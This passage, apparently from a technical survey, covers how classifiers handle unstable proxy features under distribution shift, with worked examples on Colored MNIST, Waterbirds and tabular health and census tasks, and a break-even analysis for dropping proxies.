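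Liu and colleagues replace group labels with a word for what all the classes have in common, such as "bird" or "dog". CLIP, a model trained on images and text, marks the regions of each picture that fit the word. Training then separates features that concern those regions from the rest, which the final classifier does not use. This should work when the proxy is in the background, but probably not when it is part of the object itself, such as the colour of a digit.

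The researchers also warn that methods may have become overfitted to Waterbirds, since several beat the 85.6% scored by a network given only the birds. That figure is doubtful as an upper limit, however, because Kirichenko and colleagues' bird-only network reached 95.5% on their own version of the data.

Group labels can also be present but divide the data in the wrong way. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give an example with a proxy S and a label Y, each 0 or 1:

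| | Share with Y = 1 when S = 0 | Share with Y = 1 when S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 50% |

Increasing group 2's weight gives more weight to examples with S = 1 and Y = 0, which contradict the correlation, but also to examples with S = 0 and Y = 0, which fit it. If both values of S are equally common in each group, Y = 1 is 50 percentage points more common with S = 1 than with S = 0, whatever the weights. Group DRO can only reweight whole groups, so it cannot remove the correlation.

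In a test on CelebA, Zhou and colleagues put all the blond men in one group and all the blond women in the other. Worst-group accuracy with group DRO fell from about 86% to 43–46%, hardly better than ERM's 40%. Their method, which also gives more weight to the highest-loss examples within each group, reached 83%. On tweets grouped by automatic clustering, it scored 45%, against 34% for ERM. It still needed correct group labels in the validation data, which the researchers used to choose among models.

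### Self-training on unlabelled target data

Self-training needs neither groups nor a graph, only a source classifier and unlabelled target examples. The classifier labels the target examples itself, takes a small training step as if those labels were correct, then labels them again, and so on. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, show that one version of this is equivalent to making the classifier more confident, by minimising the average of

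exp(−|score|)

where the sign of the score gives the predicted class.

This formula has no term for proxies, but minimizing it can still remove them. Suppose the proxy has become pure noise in the target domain and adds either 1 or −1 to a score. If the stable features contribute 3, the score is 4 or 2, and the average loss is 0.077. Without the proxy, the score would be 3 and the loss 0.050, so dropping the proxy lowers the loss. If the stable features contribute 0, the loss is 0.37 with the proxy and 1 without it, so dropping the proxy raises the loss. The outcome depends on which kind of example dominates. Chen and colleagues prove that the weight on the proxies shrinks towards zero if the stable features form well-separated clusters, the proxies are independent of the stable features and of the label in the target domain, and the initial classifier is reasonably accurate there and does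 not rely too much on the proxies.

In experiments, self-training raised target accuracy from 81% to 88% on a version of CelebA, and from 82% to 91% on a ten-class Colored MNIST where colour matched the digit in 95% of the source pictures. When colour matched the digit in 97% of the source pictures, the initial classifier was 72% accurate in the target domain, and self-training lowered this to 67%.

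A reversal violates the theorem's independence assumption and can also make the starting classifier worse than chance. Suppose the task in the running example is to predict whether a patient's stay will be longer than average. After a full reversal, the score is (1 − 2α)G. With α = 0.7, the score is −0.4G, so the classifier labels the sickest patients as short stays. Each training step then lowers the weights on the drivers, which were correct. With α = 0.3, the score is 0.4G and the labels are mostly correct, so training lowers the proxies' weights, eventually below zero, which is the correct sign after the reversal. Unlabelled data are not enough to distinguish these cases, because reversing the sign of every score leaves its size, and hence the loss, unchanged.

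### Adjusting to a new mix of labels and proxies

With proxy labels in the source data and unlabelled target data, one can update the predictor for the new correlation without retraining it. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, assume that inputs with a given label y and proxy value z look the same in both domains, and that only the frequencies of the combinations change. Their method has three steps:

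1. Train a model on source data to predict y and z together, and calibrate it so that its probabilities match observed frequencies.
2. Estimate how common each combination is in the target domain. Starting from the source frequencies, reweight the model's probabilities for every target example, take their average as the new estimate, and repeat until it settles.
3. For each target example, multiply the model's probability for each combination by its target frequency divided by its source frequency. Rescale the results to add up to 1, then sum over z.

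In Colored MNIST, the source model gives label 1 a probability of 0.35 for a picture whose shape indicates 1 and whose colour indicates 0. Label 1 with this colour makes up 7.5% of the source data and 45% of the target data, so its probability is multiplied by 6. Label 0 with the same colour falls from 42.5% to 5%, so its probability is multiplied by 0.12. After rescaling, label 1 has a probability of 0.96, which is correct for the target domain. The adjusted predictor uses the reversed correlation between colour and label and would be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone.

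The method has to assume that the relation between label and shape is fixed, because unlabelled pictures alone do not show whether shape or colour changed. It therefore attributes the change to colour. If shape had changed and colour were still 85% reliable, the method would reverse the wrong feature and be right only 15% of the time.

Sun and colleagues varied the correlation between label and proxy in the target data on Colored MNIST and chest X-rays. ERM performed worse as the correlation moved away from its source value, while models that ignored the proxy performed consistently. The adjusted models outperformed the models that ignored the proxy.

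The method adapts to the target's mix, so it can lose accuracy on combinations that are rare there. In the supplement to the conference version, Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2023) compare the adjusted model's worst-group accuracy with that of a model trained to ignore the correlation. The adjusted model did better on Waterbirds (93.7% against 88.4%) but worse on CelebA (51.3% against 84.7%) and MultiNLI (63.8% against 76.3%). The supplement also shows that results on the X-rays were worse and more variable without calibration.

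### Re-estimating the sign from a few target labels

A handful of target labels can replace most of these assumptions. In the running example, suppose that a predictor relies entirely on a large block of proxies, so that a full reversal lowers its R² from 0.80 to −2.40. The user then learns the outcomes of a few randomly chosen target patients. One option is to keep the old predictions and only reverse their sign if they correlate negatively with these outcomes. The other is to fit a new slope, by regressing the outcomes on the old predictions. The expected R² on further target patients, calculated from the model and ignoring leftover proxy noise, is as follows:

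| Labelled target patients | Only the sign re-estimated | Slope re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.40 | −2.40 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Five labels recover almost everything, because the sign estimated from them is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. Estimating the slope takes more labels but also works when the reversal is partial. If κ = −0.5, reversing the sign gives an R² of only 0.60, while the R² from fitting the slope still approaches 0.80.

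Neither correction works at α = ½, where the old predictions contain no signal. The user then has to fit one slope for the drivers' part of the prediction and another for the proxies' part, which gives an expected R² of 0.74 with ten labels for any α. The equivalent for a neural network is to retrain its last layer on labelled target data. Kirichenko and colleagues mention parallel work from 2022 in which this gave strong results.

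So few labels are enough only because all the proxies change together. If only half of them reversed, no single slope could restore the lost signal. A user who knew which proxies had reversed would need two slopes, but a user who had to estimate a separate weight for each of 100 proxies by least squares would need more than 100 labelled patients.

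## Whether unstable proxies should be discarded

Most of the remedies so far stop a predictor from using unstable proxies. Some researchers argue that this often does more harm than good, because proxies carry information that the measured causes lack. The two sides disagree partly about how often a proxy's correlation reverses, and partly about whether to judge a predictor by its worst or average result.

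### The worst-case argument

The case for discarding proxies rests on a theorem whose assumptions Nastl and Hardt (2024) state in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* The outcome's equation stays fixed, the inputs include all its direct causes, and every input may change by any amount. Under these assumptions, no rule has a lower worst-case error than the best rule that uses only those causes.

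The same holds in the running example. A predictor with reliance share α has a target R² of ρ(1 − α²(1 − κ)²), where κ is the factor by which the shift multiplies the proxies' coefficient. If κ can take any value, the loss is unbounded unless α = 0. Restricting κ to between −1 and 1 bounds the loss for every α, but α = 0 still gives the smallest worst-case loss.

A bounded error can still be large, as Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* Suppose the only available reading of the causal signal G has an error variance of 4, equal to the variance of G itself. A rule that uses only this reading has an R² of 0.40 in every domain. Adding 100 proxies raises the R² in the source domain to 0.80, and if the proxies can lose at most half their signal, the R² never drops below 0.60. In this example, keeping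 the proxies is better even in the worst case. Discarding them would make sense only if much larger changes were a real possibility.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal predictors do better in practice. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural split into domains. For every task they compared three sets of inputs:

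- **Causal:** inputs that almost certainly affect the outcome and that the outcome is unlikely to affect.
- **Arguably causal:** the first set plus inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
- **All:** everything in the dataset.

In the diabetes prediction task, where race defined the domains, the causal set had four inputs, including education and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure counted as an effect of diabetes.

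In all 16 tasks, the predictors with all inputs had the highest accuracy in both the source and target domains, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set came second and the causal set last. Causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy between the source and target domains than predictors with all inputs in seven tasks, and less in only one, hospital mortality, where the causal predictor simply guessed the more common label. Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, tested on the eight tasks with enough source domains, never outperformed ordinary training with the arguably causal inputs.

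One objection is that the strict set may leave out real causes, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. They chose the inputs using published research, a medical practitioner and their own judgement, and the strict set contains only 5 of the 7,491 inputs for hospital mortality. In seven of the 16 tasks, predictors based on the causal set did little more than predict the majority label. The theorem assumes that all direct causes are available, so these results do not contradict it, but they suggest that the assumption rarely holds for such data.

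To see whether a few inputs wrongly classified as causal could explain the result, Nastl and Hardt removed causal inputs one at a time and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets beat the full set only in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the better subsets left out the skill that the question tests, which is clearly a cause of whether the student answers correctly.

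A more serious objection is that the target domains may not have contained the kind of harmful shift that Salaudeen et al. say a benchmark needs to expose reliance on proxies. The data do show signs of some instability. In two of the five tasks with identifiable effects of the outcome, predictors that used only those effects did extremely badly in the target domain. But adding the same effects to the causal inputs improved target accuracy in all five.

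Nastl and Hardt suggest as an explanation that the best classifier is the same in two domains if one is a reweighted version of the other. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, for example when one state has more old people than another but the relation between age and the outcome is the same in both. It is not true when the weights also depend on the outcome. In Colored MNIST, the domains differ only in how common each combination of shape, colour and label is, yet the best classifier for one fails in another. The tabular results are therefore good evidence for keeping proxies when the make-up of a population changes, but weak evidence about cases where a correlation changes sign. Nastl and Hardt themselves name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods may be useful.

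### When a hidden common cause shifts

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the advantage of using all inputs to hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome and whose distribution differs between domains. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

Their analysis starts from I(T; T̂), the information that a prediction T̂ carries about the outcome T. With Φ for the representation and D for the domain, they show that

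I(T; T̂) = I(Φ; T | D) + ½[I(T; D) − I(T; D | Φ)] + ½[I(Φ; D) − I(Φ; D | T)] − I(Φ; T | T̂)

The first term is the information the representation gives about the outcome within a domain. The last term is the information that the final prediction step fails to use. The first bracket measures how much the outcome and the representation each differ between domains, and the second measures how much each differs once the other is taken into account. The factors of one half appear because the formula averages two ways of splitting the same quantity.

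Reddy and colleagues then claim that, with a hidden common cause, the brackets cancel if the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. Only the first and last terms would remain, so a learner should look for relations specific to each domain instead of invariant ones. The proof does not establish this in general. It requires one bracket to be at least zero and the other to be at most zero, but the rules of mutual information make the two brackets equal, so both conditions hold only when both brackets are zero. In one counterexample, the hidden cause is 0 in one domain and 1 in the other, the input copies it, and the outcome is the average of the hidden cause and the input. The input then carries no information about the outcome within either domain, but it carries one bit in the pooled data. The claim still appears as a theorem in the slides for the conference version, *When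 Shifts Happen*.

The paper's practical advice to add non-causal inputs that reveal the hidden cause does not depend on that theorem. In the earlier example of two hospitals, illness lengthens both stays and ward notes, while a staff shortage lengthens stays but shortens notes. Adding note length as an input can therefore help reveal which of the two caused a long stay.

In this example, each noise term has variance 1. Illness has variance 4 and shortage variance 1 in the first hospital, and these values are swapped in the second. A regression of stay on notes, fitted in the first hospital, has an R² of 0.25 there and −0.75 in the second. If both hospitals also record overtime, which tracks the shortage exactly but does not lengthen anyone's stay, the regression fitted in the first hospital becomes 0.8 × notes + 1.8 × overtime. Its R² is 0.70 in the first hospital and 0.72 in the second (calculated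 for this example, not reported in the paper). Once overtime accounts for the shortage, notes are a stable proxy for illness.

This works because the equations for notes and overtime are the same in both hospitals. In the running example, however, the proxies' equation changes, and adding more such proxies increases the damage. Information is also a poor measure of that damage. Within the target domain, predictions of G and −G carry exactly the same amount of information about the outcome, about 1.16 bits, but R² is 0.80 for G and −2.40 for −G.

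Reddy and colleagues' experiments partly support the advice. They used several of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, with five training methods and randomly chosen settings.

| Method | Target accuracy, causal inputs | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
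| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the gain comes from adding inputs that may well be causes. Adding the other inputs changed accuracy by less than two points and lowered it for three methods. There is weaker evidence that a hidden common cause is responsible. This evidence includes estimates, from tasks with two possible outcomes, of around 2 for I(T; D | X), the information the domain adds about the outcome once the inputs X are known. These estimates must be wrong, because a two-valued outcome cannot carry more than one bit.

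### Sorting proxies when the causes are hidden

If proxies of a hidden cause can help and other proxies can hurt, we need a way to tell them apart. *Causal Information Splitting* (Mazaheri, Mastakouri et al., 2023) proposes one. It assumes that we observe only proxies for the outcome's direct causes and effects. It measures instability as the information the domain adds about the outcome once the inputs are known, a quantity the invariant information bottleneck also penalizes.

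Whether a proxy helps depends on the hidden variable behind it. If that variable causes the outcome, the domain influences the outcome through it, so the more precisely the proxies reveal it, the less the domain matters. If the outcome and the domain both influence the variable, proxies for it hurt. For example, low income makes people eligible for Medicaid, an American public health insurance program, but during the pandemic people could also stay enrolled for longer, so enrollment indicated something different about income in 2021 than in 2019. Some proxies reflect hidden variables of both kinds, and Mazaheri and colleagues call these ambiguous.

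An analyst sorts the proxies by starting with a few whose type is already known and checking which others correlate with them among examples with the same outcome. Under the paper's assumptions, helpful and harmful proxies are independent within such a group, so a proxy that correlates with a known helpful one cannot be purely harmful, and one that correlates with a known harmful one cannot be purely helpful. A proxy that correlates with both kinds is ambiguous.

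The analyst then filters the ambiguous proxies by training a model, for each value of the outcome, to predict a helpful proxy from them. The model's predictions replace the ambiguous proxies as inputs. Among examples with the same outcome, the harmful part of an ambiguous proxy doesn't help predict the helpful proxy, so the model should leave it out. The guarantee requires that the two parts of an ambiguous proxy can in principle be separated, which Mazaheri and colleagues call their strongest assumption.

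The researchers tested the filter on American census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained on data from 2019 and tested on data from 2021. Education was the helpful proxy, and commuting time and Medicaid status were the ambiguous ones. Average accuracy over nine states was 69.8% with the filter, 68.8% with the three raw inputs and 69.2% with education alone. The filter beat the raw inputs in five states and lost in four. These gains are small, and the researchers had picked the inputs to make the effect visible.

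The method would not prevent the reversal in the running example. It assumes that the hidden variables change between domains but the way proxies reflect them does not. The proxies in the running example all reflect G, which causes the outcome, so the method would class them as helpful even though their correlations with the outcome reverse in the new domain.

### Relearning a proxy in the new domain

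Keeping a proxy does not have to mean keeping its old weight. Eastwood and colleagues, in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), use a stable predictor to relearn what the unstable features mean in the target domain, without any target labels. Colored MNIST shows the steps:

1. Shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in every domain, so the stable predictor gives each target picture a probability of 0.75 or 0.25 for label 1.
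2. Average these probabilities over the pictures whose colour indicates 1. In the test domain, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, the average is 0.40.
3. Correct for the stable predictor's mistakes. A label drawn at random from its probabilities is right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, for either class. The corrected share of label 1 is (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true figure.
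4. Multiply the odds from shape by the odds from colour. If shape indicates 1 and colour 0, the odds of label 1 are 3 × 9 = 27, a probability of 0.96.

The result is right 90% of the time, as with Sun and colleagues' method. Relearning colour this way takes about nine times as many pictures as with true labels, but unlabelled pictures are usually easy to get.

The method needs a stable predictor that is better than chance and gives accurate probabilities. It also needs the stable and unstable features to be independent among examples with the same label. Like Sun and colleagues' method, it requires knowing which feature is stable, but it doesn't need a record of each example's proxy value.

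On Colored MNIST, the method reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% before it adapted to the target domain and 27.9% for ERM. In a simulation that violated the independence condition, it still reached 88.6%, although the researchers had chosen its settings on a validation domain where the proxy was already reversed. Adapting raised accuracy by two to three points on PACS, which contains photographs and drawings. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, all methods did about equally well after proper tuning.

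The independence condition also fails in the running example, because the drivers and the proxies both contain G and remain linked even when the outcome is known. But a simpler version of the idea works. Even if the reading of G has an error variance of 4, its correlation with the average proxy is about 0.71 in the source domain and −0.71 after a reversal. Data from twenty unlabelled target patients would almost always be enough to detect the new sign, as long as the reading itself has not changed. Correcting the sign returns R² to 0.80.

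### How likely a reversal has to be

Someone who must choose a predictor before seeing any target data has to weigh the gain from the proxies against the risk. The comparison below is calculated from the model in the running example and is not a published result.

Let q be the probability that the proxies fully reverse, and let τ² be the error variance in the reading of G. Suppose that there are so many proxies that the best source predictor relies almost entirely on them. Leaving out the noise in the outcome, which no rule can avoid, the mean squared errors are:

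- with the proxies: about 0 if they stay the same, and 4V if they reverse, so 4Vq on average
- without the proxies: Vτ²/(V + τ²) in either case

Dropping the proxies gives the lower expected error once q exceeds

q* = ¼ · τ²/(V + τ²)

The fraction is the share of the reading's variance that comes from measurement error. If this fraction is one half, the break-even probability is one eighth. The table gives exact results for 100 proxies.

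| Error variance τ² | R² without proxies | R² with proxies, no reversal | R² with proxies, reversal | Break-even probability q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.780 | 0.798 | −1.84 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.798 | −2.33 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.798 | −2.38 | 12.5% |
| Drivers not measured | 0 | 0.798 | −2.39 | 25% |

When the drivers are measured very well, the proxies add almost nothing, so a 1 in 100 chance of reversal is reason enough to drop them. They are worth keeping when the drivers are not measured, unless the chance of reversal is at least 1 in 4. If the signal might vanish rather than reverse, the break-even probability is about four times as high in every row.

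Keeping the proxies at full weight and dropping them are not the only choices. The rule with the lowest expected error gives them a smaller weight, which shrinks as q grows and reaches zero only at q = ½. For τ² = 4 and q = 20%:

| Rule | R² without reversal | R² after reversal | Expected R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies at full weight | 0.80 | −2.38 | 0.16 |
| No proxies | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Best compromise | 0.63 | −0.08 | 0.49 |

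The compromise suits someone who runs many predictors and cares about their average performance. A hospital that cannot accept a single prediction rule worse than guessing would still drop the proxies. When the drivers are measured well, choosing between the compromise and dropping the proxies makes little difference. With τ² = 0.1 and q = 5%, the compromise raises the expected R² by only 0.002.

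Source data do not reveal q, and past experience with similar moves gives only limited guidance. Even if Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks were a random sample of future uses, finding no task in which dropping the proxies helped would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a probability of harm of up to 17%. That is low enough to justify keeping proxies when the causes are unmeasured, but far too high when the causes are measured well.

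Knowing how a proxy arises can be more informative than such a count. In the pneumonia project, using the predictor as planned would have deprived asthma patients of the intensive care that probably lowered their death rate. Developers should expect a predictor to fail when using it removes the reason for its correlation with the outcome, however stable that correlation has been.

A few target labels can replace a guess about q. Kostin and colleagues study how to choose among candidate rules, such as one that uses only the causes of skin cancer and one that also uses a symptom that may have shifted. They prove that reliably picking the better rule takes a number of labelled target examples proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the rules' target errors, and that no method can succeed with substantially fewer. Ordinary cross-validation may need a number proportional to 1/Δ².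 In the running example with τ² = 0.1, the rules with and without proxies differ in mean squared error by about 13 after a reversal but by only 0.09 without one. A handful of labels would therefore reveal a choice that fails badly, but confirming that the proxies still help would take far more labels and reduce the error very little.
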